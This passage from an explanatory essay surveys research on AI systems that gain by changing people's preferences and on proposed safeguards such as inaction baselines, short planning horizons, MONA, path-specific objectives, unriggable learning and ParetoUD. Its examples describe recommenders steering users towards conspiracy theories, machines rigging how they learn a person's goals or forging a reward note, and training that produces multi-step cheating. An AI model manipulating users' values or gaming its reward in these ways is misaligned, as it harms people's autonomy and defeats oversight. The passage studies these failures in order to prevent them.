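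|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stays, and it leaves her tastes alone | 10 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 4.4 |
| She moves | 0 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 5.6 |
| She stays, and it changes her tastes | 10 | 4 | 9 | 23 | 7.2 |

Under both sets of weights, the machine does best by changing her tastes. A machine that counted only her present self would help her move. One that applied Bykvist's rule to her future alone would compare the 9 with the 8 and change her tastes.

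Pettigrew's formula recommends this because he designed it to cover choices that change the chooser. His main example is Aneri, who can become a conservation officer or a police officer. Suppose she would always score conservation work at 6 and now scores police work at 2. Police training would make her more conformist, and she would then score police work at 18. If her future self has weight w, she should join the police when 18w + 2(1 − w) > 6, or w > 1/4. Aneri has only one such change available, as a side effect of a job, but a machine could search for the most effective change. If it could raise her future score to 100, a weight of just over 0.04 would be enough.

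Pettigrew recognises that giving equal weight to all of a person's selves can favour adapting to oppression over resisting it. He imagines a person who can either work to make an oppressive society slightly better or learn to approve of it as it is. Suppose the society is worth 2 to her now and a slightly better one would be worth 4 to all her selves. If she could come to score the present society at 10, its average with equal weights would be (2 + 2 + 10)/3, or about 4.7. That is more than 4, so she should learn to approve. Pettigrew finds it intolerable that someone should choose this when she could have improved the society instead. He suggests that one might give no weight to selves with impermissible values, and less weight to any self whose values are far from her present ones.

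Giving less weight to more distant selves helps. Pettigrew argues that Fernando's future self can't get his way by caring more intensely about the money, because more extreme scores put him further from the present Fernando and so reduce his weight. But if the weight falls by less than half each time the score doubles, a machine can still get a higher total by making someone more fanatical. The machine might also change a person in small steps. If it measured distance afresh each year from whoever she had become, it could change her a great deal over time, because each year's self would be close to the last.

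Giving no weight to any self that the machine has shaped can reward the machine for shaping her. The weights in every state have to add up to 1, so her future self's 0.4 must go to the other selves. If they share it in proportion to their existing weights, the past self gets 1/3 and the present self 2/3, and staying scores (10 + 8)/3 = 6.0, more than the 5.6 for moving. The machine then gains by shaping her in any way, even into someone who hates the town, because this removes the weight on the future self who wanted to leave. If the whole 0.4 goes to the present self instead, staying scores 5.2 and the machine helps her move. But shaping her still raises the score for staying from 4.4 to 5.2, so the machine would shape her if moving were impossible.

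Another repair is to count every future self the woman could become, whichever one the machine produces. The machine then gains nothing by creating the contented self, because that self already counts. Suppose the contented self would score moving at 1, and that she and the undisturbed future self each have a weight of 0.2. Staying then scores 5.8 and moving 4.2. By this method, the woman should stay for the sake of someone she need never become, even if she grows into the self who scores staying at 2. This conflicts with Bykvist's principle that a life one never leads is irrelevant. The problem also grows with the machine's power, since a machine that could turn her into anyone would have to count every possible self. The designers could avoid all this by scoring her future with the tastes she would have developed undisturbed, but that would limit the machine's influence rather than weigh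 her selves.

The argument for weighted averages does not address the difficulty either. De Finetti's theorem shows how to find a compromise within one fixed group, but here the machine compares a compromise for a group that includes the contented self with a compromise for a group that doesn't. Even if each compromise is as fair as possible to its group, the theorem gives no reason to favour the group with the higher score.

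### Nudges and later approval

Governments already face a mild form of this problem. A nudge changes how people encounter a choice, for example by making pension saving the default, without taking any options away. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term, hold that a nudge should make people better off as judged by themselves. This test is attractive because it lets people correct an official who thinks he knows what is good for them. It works well when a nudge helps someone do something she already wanted to do, such as save for old age.

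L. A. Paul and Sunstein (2019) point out that if a nudge leads someone into an experience that changes her values, she may approve of the nudge afterwards only because her values changed. Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, report that several critics see preferences that depend on the nudge as a serious obstacle to nudging. The woman whom the machine has attached to her home town will sincerely say that it did her a favour, but she would say so just as sincerely if it had attached her to the city.

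Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, takes up the challenge of finding a different test and bases it on his account of weighted selves. In the example, this has a clear advantage over waiting for her later approval, because her present preferences still count. If the past self is left out, and the future self has weight f and the present self 1 − f, staying with altered tastes scores 4 + 5f and moving scores 6 + 2f. The machine should therefore alter her tastes only if f is greater than 2/3. Relying only on her later approval amounts to setting f to 1. But the protection depends entirely on the weight. If the machine could raise her later self's score for staying to 20, any f above 1/7 would justify altering her tastes.

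The sum also leaves out how she came to have her preferences. She might score the town at 9 because she fell in love with its hills or because a machine spent a year frightening her about cities, and the score is the same either way. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, remarks that writers on changing preferences have hardly considered what they mean for autonomy. His formula can account for the difference because it allows each state its own weight. The designers could give the woman who loves the hills a higher weight than the woman who fears cities, but they would first need a way to tell acceptable influences from unacceptable ones.

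## Constraints that stop the machine from shaping preferences

A machine that adds up a person's scores can gain by changing her preferences, as in the example of the woman who loved her home town. Russell treats avoiding such incentives as a practical problem, which designers might solve without first settling how much each of her selves should count. If the machine gains nothing by changing her preferences, it has no incentive to do so, whichever theory of changing selves is right. Researchers at Berkeley, Oxford and the AI company DeepMind have proposed several ways to avoid these incentives.

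### Influence and the inaction baseline

To say that a machine influenced someone, one has to say how she would have turned out otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare her with the person she would have become if the machine had done nothing at every step. In their dynamic-reward model, her preferences over time form a sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. Chance may affect how they develop, so the inaction baseline is a probability distribution over such sequences. Two definitions follow from it:

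- A policy π influences her preferences if P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction).
- An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal by that objective influences her preferences.

Bob's case fits the second definition. If the machine does nothing, he is certain to keep his natural preferences. But over three steps, the only policy that is best by the preferences he has at each moment turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

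The definitions don't distinguish good influence from bad, or deliberate influence from accidental. They also imply that there is no influence incentive when one optimal policy manipulates the person and another leaves her alone, even though the machine could still choose the manipulative one.

Inaction is often hard to define. A news feed, for example, has to show something. Carroll and colleagues count ordinary news as inaction in one example, because a feed that ranked items by readers' votes would probably show it, but they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They argue that designers who can't define inaction have all the more reason to be careful. Defining it gets harder the longer people use a machine, because someone who has relied on one for ten years might change a great deal if it suddenly stopped acting.

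### Short planning horizons

Changing a person's preferences usually takes time, so one way to discourage a machine from doing it is to make the machine plan only a few steps ahead. A machine that plans over five steps can't learn a form of manipulation that takes six. Even if it could manipulate the person sooner, the reward might come too late to be worth the effort.

Suppose a machine earns 5 points a day by serving a woman honestly. It could instead spend 30 days changing her tastes, earning nothing, and then earn 6 points a day. Over H days, honest service yields 5H points and manipulation yields 6(H − 30). Manipulation therefore yields more only if the machine plans more than 180 days ahead.

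Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their theorem covers a person with two possible reward parameters. She starts with one, and a particular action by the machine can switch her to the other for good. Chance plays no part, and each step counts by the preferences she has at the time. Let r̄ be the average reward per step over an endless future. If

r̄(some policy after the switch) − r̄(best policy that never switches her) > ε,

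then the objective creates an influence incentive once the planning horizon is long enough. The cost of changing her doesn't matter in the end, because the machine pays it once and collects the gain at every later step. The theorem adds up rewards without discounting later ones, and heavy discounting would work much like a shorter horizon.

A short horizon can also cause harm that a longer one would prevent. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait case, clickbait scores higher than honest news at first but makes the reader lose trust in the feed. Suppose a trusting reader values honest news at 5 and clickbait at 8, while a disillusioned reader values them at 3 and 1. A machine that looks only one item ahead chooses clickbait. A machine that looks two items ahead starts with honest news, because 5 + 8 = 13 is more than 8 + 3 = 11. If it replans after each item, it always puts off the clickbait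 and keeps showing honest news. Over five items it gets 25 points, while the short-sighted machine gets 8 for clickbait and then 3 for each of four honest items, or 20 in total. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Changing the horizon removes some incentives and creates others. Carroll and colleagues show that a form of influence can be worthwhile over medium horizons but not over shorter or longer ones. They also construct an artificial case in which it switches between worthwhile and not worthwhile any number of times as the horizon grows. Designers would therefore have to know which kinds of influence are possible before they could choose a safe horizon.

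In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) have an overseer score each action by the long-run consequences she expects, and training rewards the machine for each action only by that immediate score. In small tests with language models and in a grid world, this prevented several multi-step forms of cheating that ordinary training produced. The method wasn't designed for changing preferences, and applying it to them would leave the overseer to decide which long-run changes in a person are good. The machine could still gain from influence that works in a single step, including influence on the overseer.

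### Scoring by undisturbed preferences

The machine can plan as far ahead as its designers like if its score doesn't depend on how it changes her. One proposal scores each step by the preferences she would have had at that time under inaction:

maximise the expected value of Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | inaction) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

In the example about moving, the machine could raise the equal-weight total for staying from 16 to 23 by frightening the woman about cities. If it uses the future score she would give without its influence, the total is 16 whether it frightens her or not. It then gains nothing by frightening her, and even a small drawback is a reason not to. Unlike a rule that freezes her present preferences, this rule also lets the machine adjust to changes in her preferences that would have happened anyway.

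Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested a version of this idea. A recommender system chooses which items to show a user, who then picks one. Ideally, the researchers would have used the preferences a person would develop if she could see and consider all the available content herself. Since nobody can observe that, they substituted a recommender that shows items at random. Their method has four steps:

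1. Train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it predicts their next preferences. This requires an assumed rule for how preferences produce choices.
2. Use the model to simulate how users' preferences would develop with random recommendations.
3. Simulate the same users with a new recommender, and score their choices by the preferences they have at that moment, by their starting preferences and by the preferences they would have had with random recommendations.
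4. Train the recommender to maximise the sum of the three scores.

The users were simulated too. They started with similar tastes and drifted towards those they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers also made users with certain tastes more predictable, so a recommender could increase engagement by pushing users towards those tastes. The table shows average totals over 1,000 runs.

| Recommender | By the preferences users had at each moment | By their starting preferences | By their preferences with random recommendations | Sum |
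|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, trained on engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, trained on engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Short-sighted, trained on the sum | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans ahead, trained on the sum | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The far-sighted recommender trained on engagement got the most engagement from its users, but with things they would have found worthless at the start. The short-sighted one moved users in the same direction, though less far. Training on the sum largely prevented this, but it reduced the far-sighted recommender's engagement by 30%, which a company might not consider the "slight expense" that the researchers describe. This last recommender unsurprisingly has the highest sum, since it was trained to maximise it.

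A real company couldn't look up its users' preferences, so it would have to rely on the model's estimates. When Carroll and colleagues used the model for both training and scoring, it still ranked the recommenders correctly. It estimated a sum of 15.15 for the one trained on the sum, close to the true 15.52. It was least accurate about the one trained on engagement, which most needed checking, estimating 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. Carroll and colleagues also warn that real people's preferences may change in more complicated ways, and that they chose a setting that rewarded manipulation.

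The random feed is a questionable baseline as well. In the simulation it also moved users' tastes, roughly in the opposite direction from the other recommenders. And someone without a recommender might buy a newspaper or ask her friends, rather than read random articles.

Even with a perfect baseline, this kind of scoring can favour actions that change a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of the poet. Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry. Left alone, he would never start and would keep that ambition, but if he did start, he would come to hate writing. The machine scores a poet's life by the ambition he would have kept, so it encourages him to write. Derek becomes a poet and is miserable, scoring his life at −10 at every step. The scoring rewarded the machine for getting him to live as a poet, which changed his preferences, although the change itself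 earned no reward.

### Ignoring effects that run through preferences

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) apply a similar idea to anything designers don't want the machine to use as a means to an end. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs are an example, because designers might not know which beliefs a machine should promote, or might think it wrong for a machine to promote any.

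In a diagram of causes and effects, a machine has a reason to control someone's preferences if arrows lead from its action to her preferences and from there to its reward. Farquhar and colleagues remove the first arrow when they calculate the reward. For each decision, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a default action and forecast how her preferences would develop after it.
2. For each action the machine might take, simulate everything else that would happen, with her preferences following that forecast.
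3. Take the action that earns the most reward in this simulation.
4. Observe what she actually prefers afterwards, and start again from there.

The forecast can come from simulating a trusted policy, such as random recommendations, or from a rule about how tastes usually develop. The crudest option is to assume that the user's tastes won't change. Like scoring by undisturbed preferences, the forecasting method leaves out how she would value things after the machine had changed her. It also leaves out how that change would affect her behavior. If a frightened user would check the news more often, the extra visits don't add to the machine's score.

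In one of their examples, a robot tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point, because the ice cream has mostly melted by then. The short route would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary robot pushes the person into a river and collects the 10 points. If the robot treats the person's position as delicate, it calculates as though the person will stay on the path whatever it does. The short route then earns nothing, so the robot takes the long one.

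Farquhar and colleagues also tried a robot that acts at random a tenth of the time and sometimes pushes the person in by accident. After that, it takes the short route because the person is already out of the way. This makes sense for the ice cream but is worrying for preferences. If a recommender accidentally turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, it would treat his new tastes as its starting point and cater to them from then on.

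Such accidents can be systematic. In a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Farquhar and colleagues found that their method slowed this change without noticeably reducing the system's accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer. But users' tastes still changed, because an accurate system keeps showing them topics they already like. Even random recommendations changed tastes somewhat.

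The method is therefore safe only if unintended effects are unlikely to do harm, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political views may be fairly stable, because people already hear arguments from many sides. But if the articles that interest a reader most are also the ones that would radicalise her, a system could radicalise her just by giving her interesting articles. They doubt that anyone could prove stability in advance, and think it is a matter of degree that researchers would have to test in each setting.

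Beyond a single time step, experiments generally can't isolate the effects a machine has other than by changing a person's preferences, because the same person can't have both changed and unchanged preferences at once. Designers therefore need a simulation or further assumptions to estimate those effects.

These side effects are part of why Carroll and colleagues define influence incentives more broadly. In their definition, an objective creates an influence incentive when succeeding at it always changes people, even if the change doesn't raise the score. This definition describes the danger more fully but doesn't provide a way to remove it.

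### Learning that the machine cannot rig

A machine can also exploit the way it finds out what someone wants. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies machines that learn their objective while acting on it. In the main example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. A banking career is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, and a medical career is worth 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor.

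If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. Let h be a complete history of what the machine did and saw, and E[R | h] the average of the reward functions it considers possible after h. The process is unriggable if

Σ_h P(h | π) · E[R | h]

is the same for every policy π, and riggable otherwise. A riggable process can lead the machine to accept a certain loss. If asking the mother cost 1 point whichever career was right, the child would still ask her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father.

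Unriggable learning still allows some manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a machine plays white or black at chess, and its goal is normally for its own side to win. Before the toss, the machine can reverse this rule, so that its goal will be for the other side to win. The process is unriggable because there is a 50% chance either way that the goal will be for white to win. But the machine reverses the rule, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

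Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition, under which the right objective depends only on facts that the machine's actions can't affect. A learning process is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

where μ is the environment, which is fixed before the machine acts. Its actions can reveal which environment it is in, and so which objective is right, but they can't change the answer. The child's questions meet this condition if the parents always agree.

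A counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. A machine told to maximise whatever reward someone will write down and put in an envelope an hour from now could forge the note. If its goal is instead the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched it on, forging the note gains it nothing. Armstrong and colleagues compared the two approaches in a small grid world, where each move reduces the reward by 0.1. They stipulated that one character, a mother, gives the correct answer about which reward to pursue, and had the counterfactual learner pursue the reward she would have named if it had gone straight to her.

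| What the parents say | What the ordinary learner does | Reward it expects | Its true reward | Counterfactual learner's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother to hear an answer it already knows | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids asking and takes the banker's money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

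In the second case, the ordinary learner can predict exactly what its parents would say. But its objective changes only when it receives an answer, so it scores higher by its own measure if it never asks.

For someone whose preferences change, the envelope corresponds to what she would have wanted without the machine, which is the inaction baseline again. This constraint has a drawback for Russell's programme. Armstrong and colleagues say that if people can modify the learning process while the machine is running, the process is almost certainly riggable. To prevent rigging, designers would have to work out in advance what counts as evidence of a person's preferences, and they would have little chance to correct a mistake later.

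The forum post *Optimisation in manipulating humans* points out that it isn't clear how to define such counterfactual preferences, and proposes a test that doesn't need them. If a slight change in how the machine scores preferences would lead it to give people quite different values, it is probably manipulating them. The test would catch a machine that makes people fanatical about whatever is easiest to satisfy. However, it would miss a machine that makes people agree to anything it suggests, because that strategy works under almost any scoring rule.

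### A man who wants heroin if he is given it

Even a machine that treats preferences as fixed can act like a manipulator. Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Heroin model* describes a machine that can either force heroin on a man or leave him alone. He will desperately seek more if the machine forces the drug on him, and will otherwise make a moderate effort to avoid it. The machine assumes that he is rational and that it cannot change his preferences, but it allows that what he wants may depend on his circumstances.

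Suppose a machine can either force heroin on a man or leave him alone. At first it knows little about people except that they probably consider heroin bad, so it leaves him alone. Then it learns exactly how he would behave with and without being given heroin. Only one set of preferences makes both reactions rational: he strongly wants heroin if he has been given it, and mildly prefers to avoid it if he hasn't. If satisfying a strong preference is worth 2 and a mild one 1, the machine now scores forcing heroin on him at 2 and leaving him alone at 1, so it forces heroin on him.

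According to the machine's model, it hasn't manipulated the man, because he had this conditional preference all along. Its learning is even uninfluenceable in the formal sense, since its actions can't change the fact that he has this preference. More information made the machine's behaviour worse, and still more wouldn't help, because any behaviour looks rational if the preferences behind it are complicated enough. Armstrong attributes the failure to a wrong assumption about how preferences produce behaviour. The machine should assume that forced heroin overwrites what the man wants, so his later craving is not evidence of his real preferences. This is another normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

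A commenter on the post objects that the man never gets to choose whether the machine injects him. If everything after the injection were worth 1,000 less to him, his preferences would predict the same behaviour, but the machine would leave him alone. The machine's action therefore depends on its prior assumptions. The commenter suggests comparing the two situations by whether he tries to bring about or prevent the injection. A reply explains that the original model treated the strength of his craving as a measure of reward. The commenter answers that craving might just as well show how bad it is to go without the drug.

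The objection refutes the claim that such a machine must force heroin on him, but it doesn't show that the machine is safe. If his behaviour fits both sets of preferences, his safety depends on an assumption the designers may have made without knowing it.

### Forbidding influence altogether

The devices so far remove particular reasons to change someone, but they don't stop her from changing as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues also consider a direct prohibition. The machine maximises reward by the preferences she has at each moment, but only among policies that leave the development of her preferences exactly as it would have been:

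maximise the expected value of Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), subject to P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction).

This prohibition protects Derek, because encouraging him would change his preferences. It also rules out the kind of side effect Farquhar and colleagues found in their simulation. It wouldn't necessarily protect the man in the heroin example. If the designers model him as having always wanted heroin on condition that he is given it, his θ never changes, and the injection doesn't count as influence. The prohibition works only if the model correctly separates a change of preferences from a change of circumstances.

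The baseline also includes everything else that shapes people. Suppose a betting company's advertisements would turn a woman into a gambler if the machine did nothing. The machine must not help her resist them, because her preferences would then differ from the baseline. If many machines follow the same rule, each has to treat the others' influence as part of her natural development.

The prohibition's main drawback is that it leaves the machine little to do. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing. They point out that changing people for the better may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Suppose a girl has a 10% chance of coming to love music without piano lessons and a 40% chance with them. The prohibition rules out the lessons, just as it would rule out a plan to put her off music.

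Scoring by undisturbed preferences is more permissive but can lead to the same result. Suppose she would always value an hour at the piano at −2 without the machine's lessons, but at 6 after the lessons taught her to enjoy it. The machine scores every hour at −2, so it cancels the lessons. A therapy chatbot using this method would have to judge a depressed man's recovery by the preferences he would have if he had stayed depressed. Designers who want to allow lessons and therapy have to decide which changes a person would welcome, and these constraints were meant to spare them that decision.

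## Allowing the changes a person would endorse

A machine that must not influence anyone can't teach the piano or treat depression, so Russell and several of his allies also ask which changes in a person are acceptable. A machine with a good answer could help people change in ways they would welcome without manipulating them.

### Preferences about preferences

A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called the first want a first-order desire and the second a second-order desire. *Free Will and Machines* (Li, 2021) uses this distinction to clarify what Russell means by "human preferences". AI researchers use the term "meta-preference" for a preference about which preferences to have or how they change.

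Another smoker may be happy to crave cigarettes. If both smokers buy a packet a day, a machine that learns only from their purchases can't tell them apart. The forum post *Learning (meta-)preferences* describes a similar weakness in assistance games. Because the machine assumes that people know their own reward function, the design includes no way to decide which to believe when someone says one thing and does another. The post proposes including meta-preferences directly.

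Russell discusses meta-preferences in *Human Compatible*, but he doubts that cases like the smoker's involve them. His example is a woman who wishes she wanted less cake. He argues that she already prefers a future in which she eats less of it and needs help acting on this preference. By the same reasoning, the smoker already prefers a life without cigarettes, but her craving makes it hard to act on that preference.

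Russell is more interested in meta-preferences about the processes that change preferences. Someone may expect to end up with better preferences after travelling widely, debating with people from other moral traditions or spending time alone in thought, without knowing what those preferences will be. Russell calls such processes preference-neutral because the person doesn't expect them to push her preferences in any particular direction. He compares them to experiments, whose results nobody knows in advance. He adds that neutrality isn't enough, since a blow to the head may also be neutral in this sense, but few people would expect it to improve their preferences.

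Whether a process is neutral depends on who predicts its effects. A woman may have no idea how a month in Kyoto would change her, but a machine with records of a million travellers might predict that she would come back more religious. If the machine uses such predictions to choose her destination, it also chooses how she will change. To keep the trip neutral, the machine would have to ignore its predictions or leave the choice to her.

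Many welcome changes don't come from neutral processes. Piano lessons push a girl towards loving music, and her parents may pay for them partly for that reason. Russell gives neutral processes as examples of acceptable change, so they don't settle whether a machine may offer the lessons.

### Scoring the change itself

The dynamic-reward model can express a meta-preference only indirectly. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting its reward functions also score changes from one θ to another. In a simple version of this idea, the machine would maximise the expected value of

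Σ [R_θ₀(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + M_θ₀(θ_t, a_t, θ_{t+1})],

where θ₀ stands for the person's present preferences, R is her score for what happens at each step, and M is her score for any change in her preferences. Since M also depends on the machine's action a_t, she can welcome a change if it comes about in one way and reject it if it comes about in another.

Suppose the smoker now scores a day with cigarettes at 2 and a day without them at −1. She scores losing her craving through a course she signed up for at 50, and losing it because a machine secretly put a drug in her coffee at −80. Over ten days, the totals are:

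| Machine's plan | Ten days' events | Change in her preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep her supplied with cigarettes | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Help her complete the course | −10 | 50 | 40 |
| Drug her coffee | −10 | −80 | −90 |

Because of M, the machine helps her complete the course instead of continuing to buy her cigarettes. If the contented smoker gives the days the same scores as she does but scores losing the craving at 0, the machine leaves him alone.

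A utility function over whole lives could produce the same totals, but M may be easier to learn, because the machine needs to know only how someone feels about various kinds of change, not how she scores every possible life. However, the wording of a question can alter her answer. *Constructive Alignment* cites experiments by Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate instead of its death rate, although the probabilities were identical. The smoker might say yes if a machine asked whether she wanted to be free of cigarettes, but no if it asked whether she wanted to give up one of her pleasures.

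### When the machine can influence meta-preferences

The formula uses the meta-preferences she has at the start. If it used the ones she has at each moment, the machine could change those first and then make changes she would originally have rejected. Suppose a man gives becoming a gambler a score of −500. The machine spends a week persuading him that people should try everything, a change he scores at 0. He now scores becoming a gambler at 0 too, so the machine can turn him into one without penalty. He doesn't object to either step when it happens, but he would have rejected the whole plan at the start.

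Using his original meta-preferences throughout prevents this, but it lets them overrule any he holds later. A young man from a strict sect might score losing his faith by reading its critics at −500. Thirty years later, a machine that still used this score would go on hiding the critics' books from him, even if he had become curious about them. The younger and older man disagree about which changes to allow, much as the engineer and the monk disagreed about which life was better. Adding preferences about how meta-preferences should change would only move the disagreement up another level.

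One proposed solution is to revise a person's preferences until they are consistent with her meta-preferences, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong warns that this process could take her arbitrarily far from her original preferences, because very different sets of preferences can each be consistent in this way. He also fears that it would discard much of what people care about, because very simple preferences reach equilibrium easily.

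Armstrong would instead use default rules to combine the preferences a person already has, and let her meta-preferences override those rules. For example, someone may want to be thin and also want a piece of cake. If she thinks that long-term wishes should count for more, being thin gets more weight. He also wants the result to stay fairly close to the person's starting preferences, but he doesn't let her starting self veto it, because some of those preferences may depend on false beliefs.

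This would protect the man from becoming a gambler, since the machine's plan takes him far from his original preferences. But designers would have to decide how much change to allow. A limit strict enough to stop every such plan might also prevent the other man from leaving his sect.

### Giving every possible self a veto

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that avoids choosing between a person's selves by requiring them to agree. They call it ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. Let EU_θ(π) be the total reward to expect from policy π if θ scores every step. The rule has two parts:

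- Every θ that the person could come to have must rate the policy at least as good as inaction, so EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for all θ.
- Among the policies that pass this test, the machine chooses an efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good by every θ and better by at least one.

In their example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. A machine could talk Taylor into either career or do nothing. As a cook, Taylor would prefer cooking, and as a teacher, teaching, but all three selves think that staying stuck is worst. The numbers might be:

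| Machine's policy | Score by undecided Taylor | Score by Taylor the cook | Score by Taylor the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encourage cooking | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Encourage teaching | 5 | 3 | 10 |

No policy is best by all three columns, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But both kinds of encouragement pass the test and are efficient, so the machine may choose either. The rule needs no common scale, because doubling the numbers in one column does not change the result. This gives it an advantage over Pettigrew's weighted sum. A machine gains nothing by creating a fanatical future self with enormous scores, because the other selves would still have to agree.

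A person's selves before and after a change often disagree about it. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. She scores a nudge to exercise at −100 now, but would score it at 100 once she felt energetic. The unanimity rule lets tired Diana veto the nudge, so the machine has to leave her where she is. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's with the conspiracy videos, so the rule that protects Bob also stops the machine from ever encouraging Diana. When Carroll and colleagues apply the rule to five cases of influence, the machine does nothing in four of them, if ordinary news counts as inaction.

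The rule also gives a veto to selves who may never exist. Suppose every self may now score changes of preference, and the smoker rates the course at 40 and cigarettes at 20. If she took the course, she would be glad she did. But suppose the machine could also persuade her to love smoking, after which she would rate the course at −10 and cigarettes at 20. This contented smoker is one of the selves she could become, so the course fails the test. A more persuasive machine could create more such selves, so it would face more vetoes. Designers could exclude selves that only manipulation would produce, but they would then need a separate account of manipulation.

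Even unanimous approval doesn't guarantee that the influence is good. In an example that Carroll and colleagues admit is somewhat implausible, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. A machine can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. The rule permits this because all his possible selves rate drinking two units at least as highly as drinking one. But the score he gives his situation falls from −1 to −5, since he is now worried and still missing his target. None of his selves can object to being made anxious, because the model doesn't let them score a change in preferences. Adding M would let them do so.

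Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is very cautious, but reply that if a system can't do anything that all of a person's selves would accept, its designers might reconsider whether to build it. This is a good answer for a feed that promotes conspiracy theories, but less convincing for a therapy chatbot whose patient is too depressed to see any point in treatment.

### Which processes of change are legitimate

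Nora Ammann, a researcher in AI alignment, asks how a change comes about. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Her argument rests on the premises that human values are malleable, that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how values change. The argument also appears in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*.

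Her view differs from constraints that only stop a machine from shaping people, because it includes a duty not to prevent legitimate change. A machine may violate this duty by canceling a girl's piano lessons or hiding books from a man who has doubts about his faith, even though their preferences stay the same.

Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes procedures. A fairly elected government can be legitimate even if it governs badly. Similarly, she wants to judge how someone acquired a value without first judging the value itself. In her example, Daniel and Elsa both come to love jazz, but only Daniel's change seems fine. Since both end up with the same value, Ammann proposes that the difference lies in how far each of them directed the change.

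Her criterion can distinguish two cases that looked the same in Pettigrew's weighted sum: the woman who loves the hills of her home town and the woman whom a machine made afraid of cities. The first woman could explore other places and change her mind, whereas the machine controlled what the second woman saw to prevent her from doing that.

Antidepressants are a harder case. They can change what a patient cares about, and few people would call that illegitimate. It may matter that she takes them voluntarily, but she might agree without knowing about a rare side effect that will alter her personality. Requiring her to approve the specific change in advance would solve this problem, but it would also rule out the unforeseen changes that Russell hopes people will get from travel and debate.

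People also absorb many values from those around them. Political leaders encourage nationalism, and employers benefit when their staff care about professional success for its own sake. If self-determination means freedom from all such influence, hardly any value is legitimate. A defender can reply that self-determination is a matter of degree, and that a machine should at least not make people less able to question their values.

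The criterion also brings in a value the person may not share. Suppose the engineer enters the monastery and takes a vow of obedience. He wants his superiors to form his character and hopes to lose the habit of directing his own life. One could call the change legitimate because he chose to enter, or illegitimate because he is giving up the ability to reconsider. His preferences don't decide between these standards. If the machine chooses between them based on how much he values self-determination, it relies on a meta-preference that the monastery is also changing.

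The best reply is that any test requires some value judgement, and that people who disagree about religion can still agree that nobody should trick others into joining one. This seems right for deception and coercion. People agree less about upbringing, because parents deliberately shape children who are too young to consent, and a machine that tutored a child for ten years would raise a similar problem.

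### Governing how preferences form

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran go further in *Constructive Alignment* and propose governing the whole course of a person's preferences. They argue that people partly construct their preferences through interaction. For example, people often value an option more highly after choosing it, mostly when they had no strong preference to begin with. A machine that offers someone choices to learn her preferences may therefore help form them.

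Their model resembles the dynamic-reward model, with three additions:

- It represents a person's beliefs separately from her preferences.
- It divides her preferences into layers, from momentary wants and practical goals to her identity and her most general values.
- It distinguishes what the machine does from how the interaction is set up, for instance the way an app presents its options, which designers can change.

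The machine tries to maximise its estimate of a person's well-being over the whole course of events, but only with policies that meet certain conditions. Kanwal and Tran call these conditions meta-preferences, although the conditions may not match what a particular person wants.

| Condition | What it requires of the machine | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limit conflict between layers, such as working for one's family so hard that the family suffers | Σ γᵗ D_coh(t) ≤ ε_coh |
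| Reflective endorsement | Limit how dissatisfied she would be when looking back at the end | D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl |
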